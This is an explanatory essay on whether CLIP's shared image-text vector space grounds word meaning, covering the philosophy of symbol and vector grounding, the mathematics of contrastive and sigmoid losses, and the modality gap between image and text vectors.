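# CLIP and the grounding of language in vision: what shared image-text vector spaces show and what they leave open

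## What it means for a word to be grounded

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an artificial intelligence model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI released it in 2021. It has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on captioned pictures from the internet adjusts both networks until they produce similar lists for a picture and its caption. The finished model can then choose the best label for a photograph from several candidates or find the photographs that fit a description. Developers have built it into many later systems that handle images and text together.

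CLIP also bears on an older question from philosophy and cognitive science about what connects a word to the thing it is about. Researchers call this connection grounding. The word "dog" is about dogs, though it neither sounds nor looks like one, and an English speaker who hears it can go and find a dog. A computer program can print the word where it belongs, but it is much less clear whether the word is about dogs for the program or only for the people who read the output. CLIP is a good case for studying this question because it was trained on photographs of dogs as well as the word.

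Some recent work treats models of this kind as at least part of an answer. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026), which examines how such models handle concrete and abstract words, describes joint representations of text and vision as a scalable route to grounding. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), software agents that perceive through CLIP play a game of referring to things, and the paper takes the lists of numbers in their memory to be the basis of symbol grounding.

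### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could have a meaning of their own, rather than one borrowed from the people who read them. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of characters with other strings, so looking those up leads only to more strings and never to what any of them means. A person who already speaks another language might still manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad then considers a harder case, in which someone has to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary alone. A program that only manipulates symbols is in roughly that position, and adding every book ever written in Chinese would not help.

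Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020) made a related point in *Climbing towards NLU* about language models, which learn from text alone. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat over an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one speaker will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other person sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how the building went, or needs advice on fighting off a bear with some sticks, the octopus has no idea what coconuts or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as the link from form to something outside language,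 above all to what a speaker intends to communicate.

Neither story is about a learner with pictures, though Bender and Koller do discuss photographs. They imagine a model trained on English text and a large set of unlabelled photos, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then shows it a photo and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They call this test ridiculous because the training data never linked the word "dog" to the animals. CLIP's training data does link words to pictures. Bender and Koller also grant that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text that comes with grounding data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. The octopus argument therefore leaves open whether CLIP learns meaning.

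Harnad's own solution is closer still to CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. He proposed that the mind has two kinds of representation below the level of words. "Iconic" representations are inner copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, and are enough for judging whether two horses look alike. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything a person might confuse with them, and the name "horse" attaches to that category. In 1990 he suggested finding those features with a neural network that receives iconic representations together with their names and learns to sort them from confusable alternatives.

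Not every word has to be grounded directly. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, a learner can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and the new word inherits their grounding. Someone who has never seen a zebra could then recognise one. If this method works, abstract words such as "justice" could also be grounded through definitions, without images. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses the structure of dictionaries to study how many words a reader must already have grounded by other means before definitions can supply the rest.

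Harnad added two reservations that matter for CLIP. First, an icon no more means the object than the image in a camera does. Second, a stock of names, each correctly attached to its category, is still only an "inert taxonomy" until the system can combine the names into propositions, such as that a zebra is a horse with stripes. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad holds that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that connects words to the things they refer to. His standard is a robot whose speech and interactions with the physical world are both indistinguishable from a person's.

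The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which Harnad was building on, describes a person who follows a rulebook to produce fluent Chinese replies without understanding any Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts Searle's objection that adding cameras and microphones to the room would supply "just more Chinese", because their output would reach the person as more symbols to manipulate. A defender of CLIP needs a reply to this objection, since CLIP receives pictures as arrays of numbers.

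### Words as lists of numbers

Harnad's problem concerned symbols, whereas CLIP works with vectors, which are not symbols in the classical sense. A vector is a list of numbers that can be treated as the position of a point. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and three fix a point in a room. Several hundred fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, but one can still calculate distances and angles in it. An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector, and the vector it produces for an image or text is called the embedding of that image or text.

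In a simplified, invented example, an encoder produces (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) for "dog", (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) for "wolf" and (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) for "teapot". "Dog" is then near "wolf" and far from "teapot". The individual numbers usually have no identifiable meaning; the useful information is in the points' relative positions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both map their inputs into the same space, so one can measure how close a photograph is to a phrase. The text encoder produces one vector for a whole text, so "CLIP's vector for *dog*" is shorthand for its vector for some short text such as "a photo of a dog".

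Harnad thought that a neural network escapes the old problem as long as nobody asks it to be a symbol system. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first posted in 2023 and published in final form in 2026. They think the problem remains when vectors replace symbols, and they ask whether the vectors inside a model trained on text are ever about dogs, uranium or rainstorms. Nothing in the list (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) makes it about dogs, and its nearness to the list for "wolf" does not obviously help if nothing makes that list about wolves either.

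### Five things that people call grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding", and a model can be grounded in one sense without being grounded in another.

- *Referential grounding* is whatever makes a representation be about a thing in the world, independently of how people interpret it. It connects the vector for "dog" to dogs, the animals.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word's representation to representations from the senses or from movement. It links "dog" to an inner image of a dog, to the sound of barking, perhaps to the movement of a hand stroking fur.
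- *Relational grounding* is the part of a word's meaning that its relations to other words fix. "Dog" goes with "pet", "furry" and "puppy", and anything that is a dog is an animal.
- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers do when they check that they are using a word alike. One says "the dog got out again", the other asks whether that means the terrier or the neighbour's spaniel.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects a word to a store of knowledge, so that "dog" leads to an entry recording that dogs are mammals and that adults have forty-two teeth.

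Coelho Mollo and Millière treat referential grounding as fundamental because the other kinds make one representation depend on another, much as a dictionary defines words with other words. If "dog" is linked to an inner image of a dog, we still have to explain what makes that image an image of a dog. The same question arises if the word is linked to "pet" and "furry", or to an entry in a knowledge base. Two speakers can agree on what "dog" means only if their own thoughts are already about something. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) accepts that referential grounding is the notion that matters for the vector problem but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

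Researchers agree less about how much meaning relations among words can provide. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) contrasts Bender and Koller with several researchers who expect much more from text. Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and Søgaard argues that even reference is probably learnable from raw text. Rhee (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. In Rhee's view, relations among words do not replace reference, but any reference a language model has must come through them, because people's dealings with real dogs, for example, leave traces in how they write.

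Rhee also doubts that reference is a link between one word and one object. Nobody can inspect such a link in another person's head. People judge that someone is talking about dogs from a pattern of behaviour. For example, the person tells dogs from wolves, accepts correction about a coyote, and can return to the same dog later in the conversation. If reference consists of such a pattern, a link between a single vector and a single kind of thing may not be enough for it.

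Three of the five notions matter for CLIP. Referential grounding is what people usually hope for when they call a model's words grounded. Sensorimotor grounding is closest to CLIP's design, which places text and image vectors in one space. Relational grounding matters because every position in a vector space is relative to others, and because it is the kind of grounding that a model trained without pictures most plausibly has.

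Epistemic grounding does not apply to CLIP, which consults no knowledge base. Communicative grounding is harder to dismiss. Bender and Koller define meaning by what speakers intend, and they cite evidence that children learn words by sharing attention with someone: toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label from a person who attended to the object with them, but not from a person speaking behind a screen. CLIP has no such exchanges. If words needed them to have any meaning at all, CLIP's words would have none, whatever its vectors looked like, so it is more useful to ask what pictures and captions can do without such exchanges.

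### The argument from CLIP to grounding

The argument that CLIP's design grounds its words rarely appears in full. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. CLIP places words and pictures in one space.
2. In that space, matching words and pictures lie close together.
3. A word that is tied to pictures of its referent is tied to the referent.
4. So CLIP's words are grounded.

Both the model's design and training and measurements of its vectors bear on premise 1. Engineers designed the two encoders to produce vectors with the same number of entries. "One space" could mean something stronger, for instance that the same pattern marks furriness in the vector for a photograph and in the vector for a phrase. To test this, researchers have to examine where the image and text vectors fall and what information they can read from each.

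The evidence for premise 2 comes from matching tests, in which an experimenter gives the model a picture and several texts and sees which text scores highest. The test is easy when the texts are "a dog" and "a teapot". It is harder when they are "a dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog", because both contain the same words but only one fits the picture. Results on the harder test help show whether "matching" covers only the things a caption mentions or also what the caption says about them.

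Premise 3 is a claim about reference that does not mention CLIP, and no test score alone could establish it. The evidence for or against it is mostly philosophical argument, along with facts about how a model acquired its vectors. For grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that an internal state carry information about a thing in the world and that evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information. On their account, whether CLIP's words are grounded depends partly on what its training rewarded. The ambiguity of pictures is also evidence, since a photograph of a dog also shows an animal, fur and very often a lawn, and a caption may not settle which of these a word refers to. Comparisons with systems that have touch, or that act on the things they talk about, are relevant too.

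The premise is only that a tie to pictures is enough to ground a word, so it could still be true if words can be grounded in other ways. They probably can, since people refer to Napoleon and to black holes without having perceived either, as Rhee notes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and suggests that the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way, might be enough for grounding. If so, a model could ground words without pictures, and evidence from models that learned from text alone would become relevant.

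There is also a small gap between the second premise, which is about distance in a space, and the third, which is about a word being "tied" to pictures. A critic could accept both premises and still deny that nearness is the right sort of tie.

The conclusion's meaning depends on which notion of grounding it uses. If "grounded" means sensorimotor grounding, a link between a word's vector and vectors from pictures, then premises 1 and 2 almost amount to the conclusion, and premise 3 is unnecessary. If it means that CLIP's vector for "dog" is about dogs whether or not anyone interprets it that way, then the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3.

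## How contrastive training places pictures and captions in one space

The first two premises of this argument are about the single space that CLIP's training produces, in which matching words and pictures lie close together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes the training task as "predicting which caption goes with which image". The method is contrastive training, which raises the similarity of true image-caption pairs relative to mismatched pairs. It sets no target for how similar a true pair should be, which affects what "close together" can mean in premise 2.

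### The captions and the encoders

Existing collections of captioned pictures were too small to train CLIP. Two carefully labelled ones had about 100,000 training photos each. A third had 100 million, but many of those had a camera's file name for a title, and filtering for natural English titles or descriptions left only 15 million. Radford and colleagues therefore gathered 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They compiled 500,000 search queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and looked for pairs whose text contained one of them. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query to limit the share of common subjects.

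These pairs are passive paired data, meaning recorded images and captions that the model did not choose, cause or test. Most of the people who wrote the captions presumably did so for purposes such as selling a bicycle or showing friends their dog, not to teach anyone what the words mean.

At first Radford and colleagues trained a model to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly. People write all sorts of things next to a picture, which makes their exact words hard to predict. A simpler model, which predicted the caption's words without their order, learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) three times as fast. Training the model only to match whole texts with images made learning another four times more efficient. They chose this contrastive task because it saved computation, and did not offer it as a theory of how words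 get their meaning.

CLIP's image encoder is either a ResNet, an older type of network, or a Vision Transformer, a newer type that cuts the image into square patches. The text encoder is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It splits the text into pieces from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and its output at the end of the text represents the whole text. Both encoders start with random settings, so at first the vector for "a dog" is no closer to photos of dogs than to photos of teapots.

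The two networks can output vectors with different numbers of entries. A final step multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, which gives both the same number of entries, and then rescales each to length 1. The vectors then differ only in direction, and the score for a match is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. This equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

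This is the shared space of premise 1. An engineer could attach the same final step to networks for any two modalities, or kinds of input, such as weather readings and chess positions, so any information in the cosines comes from the training.

### Scoring every caption against every picture

CLIP learns from one batch of image-caption pairs at a time. For example, if a batch contains captioned photographs of a dog, a teapot and a bicycle, the program calculates the cosine for all nine combinations of photograph and caption.

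| | "our dog Max" | "antique teapot" | "bike for sale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Teapot photo | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bicycle photo | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A batch of N image-caption pairs gives an N × N table, with the N true pairs on the diagonal. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each table had more than a billion cells.

One can read each row as a multiple-choice question: which of these captions came with this photograph? To turn the cosines into probabilities, the program divides each one by a number called the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and divides that by the total for the row. This last operation is the softmax function. The loss for the row is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the true caption receives. It is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The columns work the same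 way in the other direction, with one caption and N candidate photographs. The loss for the batch averages both:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image *i* and text *j*, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The first fraction is for the rows and the second is for the columns. The loss is a *symmetric* cross-entropy because it treats images and texts alike. Training lowers it by adjusting both encoders in small steps.

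The temperature sets how much a difference in cosine affects the probabilities. In the dog photo's row, the cosines are 0.30 for the true caption and 0.20 for each of the other two. CLIP's training starts at a temperature of 0.07. Dividing the cosines by 0.07 gives about 4.29, 2.86 and 2.86, and the exponentials of these are 72.7, 17.4 and 17.4. The true caption's probability is 72.7/107.5, or about 0.68. With the same vectors and a temperature of 0.01, dividing gives 30, 20 and 20. The exponential of 30 is about 22,000 times that of 20, so the true caption's probability rises to about 0.9999 and the row's loss falls from 0.39 to 0.0001.

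A low temperature helps only if the true caption already has the highest score. If "antique teapot" had scored 0.30 with the dog photo and the true caption 0.20, lowering the temperature from 0.07 to 0.01 would have raised the loss for that row from about 1.8 to about 10.

CLIP's training adjusts the temperature along with the encoders. Training became unstable when the temperature fell too low, so Radford and colleagues kept it at or above 0.01, which limits the multiplier on the cosines to 100. The finished models use that maximum multiplier. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which tests how such models handle uncertain cases, reports a multiplier of 100 for both OpenAI's CLIP and a version trained on a public dataset.

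A real batch is harder than the example, because each photograph has 32,767 wrong captions. If every wrong caption had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the photograph and the true one had 0.30, the true caption would get a probability of only about 0.40, even at a temperature of 0.01. A lead of 0.15 would raise that probability to 0.99. The required lead therefore grows slowly with batch size and stays small compared with the full range of the cosine.

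So training needs a margin between true and false pairs, but the two vectors of a true pair never have to coincide. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and 0.20 to about 78. The vectors of the true pair in the example are not far from perpendicular, yet the loss is almost zero.

In older mathematical results, the two vectors of each pair coincide at the optimum, but those results assume either that the space has more dimensions than there are pairs or that the number of pairs grows without limit. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, point out that practice fits neither assumption, since one of CLIP's successors has about a thousand dimensions for some ten billion pairs. They prove that if training can keep lowering the temperature, the image-to-caption half of CLIP's loss can approach zero in any arrangement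 where each image's similarity score with its own caption exceeds its scores with all other captions by some margin. In every such arrangement, a search for the caption closest to an image also finds the right one. Image and text vectors can therefore lie far apart even when every match is correct. In CLIP they do occupy separate regions of the space, which is known as the modality gap.

Premise 2 therefore needs rewording. What training gives is that matching words and pictures lie *closer* than mismatched ones.

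### Labelling pictures without labelled examples

The best-known evidence for that weaker premise is zero-shot classification, which labels an image by picking the closest of several label texts, without training on those labels. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and teapots, one writes a text for each category, such as "A photo of a dog.", and computes its vector. One then computes each photograph's vector and chooses the text with the highest cosine, so adding a category only requires writing another text.

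CLIP's classification is called "zero-shot" because the model was given no labelled examples from the test dataset, though its training data almost certainly included many captions containing the word "dog". Radford and colleagues use the term for generalising to unseen *datasets*, whereas computer vision researchers usually use it for generalising to unseen kinds of object.

The wording of the labels also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer", a dog breed in a dataset of pets, could also mean an athlete. Single words were also rare as captions in the training data, so a label does better when it resembles a caption. Putting the name into "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 such phrasings added another 3.5.

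With these aids, the best CLIP model of 2021 labelled 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 11.5 per cent for the earlier zero-shot system that Radford and colleagues used as a baseline. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled examples. Using only label texts also worked about as well as training a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on frozen vectors) on CLIP's image vectors with four labelled pictures per class. Radford and colleagues' explanation is that a text can specify a concept directly, whereas a single picture shows many things at once. CLIP was much weaker at counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car and classifying satellite images.

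These results show that the learned ordering extends to pictures and datasets outside the training data, but zero-shot classification repeats the training task with new material. Radford and colleagues describe each training batch as a small classification test with 32,768 classes and one example of each. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) presents a method that uses no mismatched pairs and instead trains a network to predict one modality's vector from the other's. Some zero-shot ability still emerges, so mismatched pairs are not strictly necessary for a shared space. But on a large dataset the method trails contrastive models, which the paper attributes to zero-shot tests measuring exactly what contrastive training optimises.

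### What later models changed

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the main change to the loss with SigLIP, described in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023). CLIP's softmax scores each caption relative to the others in its row, so the program has to handle the whole row at once. SigLIP instead treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no decision about whether the image and text belong together.

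$$L_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The multiplier *t* serves as the inverse of the temperature, and the bias *b*, also learned, shifts every score equally. Because nearly all pairs in a large batch are mismatched, Zhai and colleagues start *b* at −10 so that the model begins training by predicting "no match" for nearly every pair.

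If a model has a bias term, we can calculate the cosine above which it treats a picture and a caption as a match. *The Margin Knows the Background* lists a multiplier of 117.3 and a bias of −12.9 for one released SigLIP model. The multiplied cosine and the bias cancel at a cosine of 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees. Above that cosine, the model's formula already gives a probability of more than one half that the pair belongs together.

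Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss clearly outperformed CLIP's in batches of fewer than about 16,000 pairs, and that the gap narrowed in larger batches. They tried batches of up to a million but found that about 32,000 was enough. Batch size matters because the model learns to distinguish the true caption from the others in the batch. This resembles Harnad's proposal that a network learn to sort named things from whatever might be confused with them, except that here the alternatives are random. A batch with one dog and no wolves doesn't train the encoders to tell dogs from wolves. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, doubled their batch to 64,000 and gained 0.6 points on ImageNet, which they attribute to a higher chance of including such difficult alternatives. However, the model also saw twice as many pairs in total, so the larger batch may not account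 for the whole gain.

Current successors differ from CLIP in loss, data and score:

| Model | Source | Loss | Pairs seen in training, with repeats | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | Radford and colleagues | Softmax | About 13 billion | 76.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | Tschannen and colleagues | Sigmoid, with added tasks | 40 billion | 85.0% |
| Meta CLIP 2 (2025) | Meta FAIR | Softmax | 29 billion | 81.3% |
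| Perception Encoder (2025) | Bolya and colleagues | Softmax | 86 billion | 85.4% |

In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name on 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages and added training tasks for its image encoder. A temporary add-on uses the encoder's output to write captions and locate the regions that a phrase describes. Late in training, the encoder also has to produce similar vectors for part of an image and for the whole, and to predict the vectors of hidden patches. SigLIP 2 is still a standard choice, and its variants take the first nine places in a ranking of image encoders for multimodal language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

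Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) keeps CLIP's loss and extends the data to 329 languages. It matches captions against a list of concepts and caps the number of pictures for each, because "cat" and "dog" would otherwise appear millions of times and "Taipei 101" hardly at all. Perception Encoder also keeps CLIP's loss but changes many details of the training, then continues with captioned videos. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improves the match between a text and individual patches of an image.

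The models also differ in size and image resolution, so their accuracies are not a controlled comparison. But the two highest-scoring models use different losses, and Perception Encoder scored nine points higher than CLIP using the same loss. All four models learn by distinguishing true image-caption pairs from mismatched ones.

### What the best possible score would be

Training pushes the encoders towards producing the scores that would minimize the loss if each combination of image and text could have any score.

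Take one row of the table, with an image *x* and N captions. One caption came with the image and the rest are random captions from the dataset. Someone who knew all the relevant probabilities would compare how often each caption accompanies such an image, $p(y \mid x)$, with how often it turns up in general, $p(y)$. A caption that turns up everywhere is weak evidence of a match. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $y_i$ is the true one is

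$$\frac{p(y_i \mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_{j} p(y_j \mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

CLIP's softmax has the same form, with the exponential of the score in place of each ratio. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the correct ones, so at the optimum the exponential of the score is proportional to that ratio. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which named this type of loss InfoNCE, derives this result and notes that it does not depend on the number of mismatches.

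The rows alone would still allow each image to add a constant of its own to all its scores, and the columns alone would allow the same for each caption. With rows and columns together, only one constant for the whole table remains. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state the optimum for CLIP's symmetric loss:

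$$\frac{\text{cosine}(x,y)}{\tau} = \ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the text. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if people attached captions to pictures at random. It is zero when the two rates are equal, positive when the pairing is more common than chance, and negative when it is less common.

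The sigmoid loss leads to the same result. A batch of N matched pairs contains N − 1 mismatched image-caption combinations for each matched one, so the best score for a combination is its pointwise mutual information minus the logarithm of N − 1. That logarithm is the same for every combination, so the bias term can absorb it.

The formula assumes that images and texts recur, though most photographs on the web appear once, with one caption. If the encoders only had to memorise those single occurrences, the ideal scores would be extreme, which is the case Bangachev and colleagues analyse. But the encoders also give similar vectors to similar photographs, so the captions of many thousands of dog photos together affect the score of a new one. It is therefore best to read $p(x,y)$ as a probability for *kinds* of picture and text, and the formula as an idealisation that a real model approaches.

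CLIP's training assumes that a caption from another pair in the batch is unrelated to the image, an assumption Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". Two dog photos may land in the same batch, each with a caption that fits both, and training will push one photo away from the other's caption. Over many batches, these pushes do not cancel the general pattern, because dog captions still occur with dog photos far more often than they would by chance.

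CLIP is a co-occurrence model whose contexts are pictures. A text-only co-occurrence model learns about "dog" from the words that appear near it, such as "bark" and "leash", while CLIP learns about it from the photographs paired with it. The pictures add information that Bender and Koller's octopus never had, but both kinds of model estimate how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance.

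### A true caption with a low score

Even for a model that has learned perfectly, how often a caption occurs with a kind of picture may not show whether the caption is true of it. For example, a dataset might contain only two kinds of picture, dogs and cats, and only two captions, "a dog" and "a pet". Half the pictures show dogs, while 40 per cent of the captions are "a dog" and 60 per cent are "a pet".

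| Pair | Share of the dataset | Share expected by chance | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo, "a dog" | 0.35 | 0.20 | ln 1.75 = 0.56 |
| Dog photo, "a pet" | 0.15 | 0.30 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Cat photo, "a dog" | 0.05 | 0.20 | ln 0.25 = −1.39 |
| Cat photo, "a pet" | 0.45 | 0.30 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |

If all these animals are pets, the caption "a pet" is equally true of the dog photos and the cat photos, but it scores −0.69 with the dogs and 0.41 with the cats. The scores differ because the people in this example usually write "a dog" under a dog and use "a pet" mostly for cats. More data of the same kind would not remove the difference, because the scores are already calculated from the exact probabilities.

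The score for "a pet" is negative because the example dataset contains nothing but pets. If nine tenths of the dataset were teapots with their own captions, "a pet" would score ln 5, or 1.61, with the dog photos, well above its score with any teapot. So closeness does separate true captions from wholly irrelevant ones. But "a pet" would still score 1.25 below "a dog" for the same photos, as before. The caption "a dog", occasionally written under a cat by mistake, would now score 0.92 with cat photos, which is above chance although the caption is false.

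True captions for the same picture can also score differently when some are more specific than others. Suppose one picture in ten shows a dog and one in a hundred shows a poodle, and people write "a poodle" only under poodles and "a dog" equally often under every breed. For a photo of a poodle, "a poodle" then scores ln 100, or 4.6, and "a dog" scores ln 10, or 2.3. The specific caption scores higher because it narrows down the picture more.

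These differences are tiny in CLIP's vectors. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap of 1.25 between "a dog" and "a pet" corresponds to a cosine difference of 0.0125.

Zero-shot tests on ImageNet largely hide the problem. Only one label per photograph counts as correct, and the others are mostly false of it, so the label people would typically write is usually also the true one. In the example, people caption dog photos "a dog" at a rate of 0.70 and "a pet" at a rate of 0.30. Given those two options for the dog photo, the ideal model would assign them probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22, because its score discounts "a pet" for being the more common caption overall. The 0.22 does not mean that the photo is probably not of a pet.

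The probabilities also depend on how the data were selected. If a curator deleted half the "a pet" captions at random, as CLIP and Meta CLIP 2 do to thin out common subjects, the ideal score of "a pet" with dog photos would fall from −0.69 to −0.89. A caption's closeness to a picture can therefore change even when the animals, the photographs and the meaning of the words stay the same. Closeness reflects both what people write under pictures and which captions a curator keeps, and anyone who uses it as evidence that a word is tied to its referent has to allow for both.

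### Too few dimensions for the ideal scores

No real CLIP model can match the ideal scores exactly, because its vectors have too few entries. Uesaka and colleagues show this using the rank of a table, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. A table of scores from vectors with *d* entries has a rank of at most *d*, or *d* + 1 with the constant. The ideal table for N distinct images and texts can have a rank as high as N. Perception Encoder's vectors have 1,024 or 1,280 entries, depending on model size, while the images and texts number in the billions. If the ideal table has a higher rank than the vectors allow, some scores must be wrong.

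How far off the scores are depends on the data. Thousands of dog photos that fit much the same captions have nearly identical rows, so a few dimensions can represent them all. Errors presumably appear first in rare distinctions, because mistakes about them add little to the average loss. Uesaka and colleagues also show that if no score is off by more than some amount, the resulting classifier's loss rises by at most twice that amount.

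They suspect that a single point is a poor way to represent a picture or caption. The caption "a photo of dogs" fits many pictures, "a photo of poodles" fits some of those, and a picture of poodles should lie close to both captions. They instead have each encoder produce a set of weighted points, and they compare the sets using a more flexible formula than the cosine. In theory, the resulting scores can come arbitrarily close to the ideal ones. They trained such models on 3 million and on 12 million captioned images. With the smaller dataset, a linear classifier trained on the image vectors reached an average accuracy of 69.0 per cent on 13 benchmarks, up from 67.0 per cent.

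Uesaka and colleagues' results leave it unclear how much the shortage of dimensions matters in practice. They also tested a version that kept the weighted points but compared them with ordinary inner products, which restores the limit on rank. Its average zero-shot accuracy was 27.25 per cent, against 27.04 for the full method. Both models were small by current standards, and a larger one might benefit more from removing the limit. In any case, more dimensions or a better formula would bring the scores closer to the pointwise mutual information, which ranks "a pet" below "a dog" for the dog photos.

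## Whether pictures and words share concepts inside CLIP

The argument for grounding starts from the premise that CLIP places words and pictures in one space, which can mean three things. The vectors may share a coordinate system, as CLIP's do by design. They may lie in the same region, with images and texts mixed together, but CLIP's do not. Or they may share concepts, with the same pattern representing furriness in both photographs and phrases. Vectors in separate regions could still share concepts, as an invented example with three coordinates shows.

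| Input | Vector |
|---|---|
| Dog photo | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| Teapot photo | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| "a dog" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
| "a teapot" | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

The first coordinate stands for dogs and the second for teapots. The third only separates photographs from texts. The dog photo has a cosine of 0.28 with "a dog" and −0.36 with "a teapot", so a search for its caption finds "a dog". But its cosine with the teapot photo is 0.36, so it is closer to that photo than to its own caption. If we set the third coordinate to zero, each photo has the same vector as its caption.

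In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP-style model to put captions and photographs into one searchable collection. Whether they searched with a text or a photograph, the closest results were all of the same kind as the query.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the first account of this separation and named it the modality gap. Their measure, still the usual one, is the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector:

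$$\text{gap} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \right\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of image *i* and $y_i$ is the vector of its caption. All the vectors have length 1, so the largest possible gap is 2. The gap is 1.2 in the invented example, and it was 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned photographs. Liang and colleagues found the same separation in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

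The measure compares only averages, so a gap of zero would not guarantee that each photograph lies near its own caption. Grassucci and colleagues therefore also report the average cosine of matching image-caption pairs. Their CLIP-style model has a gap of 0.47 and an average cosine of 0.34, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees.

Most of the distance between the means lies along a single direction, as in the example. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, examined 23 combinations of model and dataset. In each, one direction accounted for at least 94.4 per cent of the squared distance. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that two coordinates were enough to tell image vectors from text vectors without error.

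### Why the gap appears

Part of the gap between image and text vectors exists before training. An encoder with random weights produces similar vectors even for very different inputs, so its vectors occupy a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 between the vectors of different images. Each new set of random weights gives a different cone, and because CLIP has two encoders, its image and text vectors start out in different cones.

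To test how much the initial gap matters, Liang and colleagues trained two models from scratch. One began with a gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30. For the other, they rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors before training, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04. Training then widened it to 0.75. The initial separation between the cones therefore affects the size of the final gap, but training can produce a gap even when the cones start close together.

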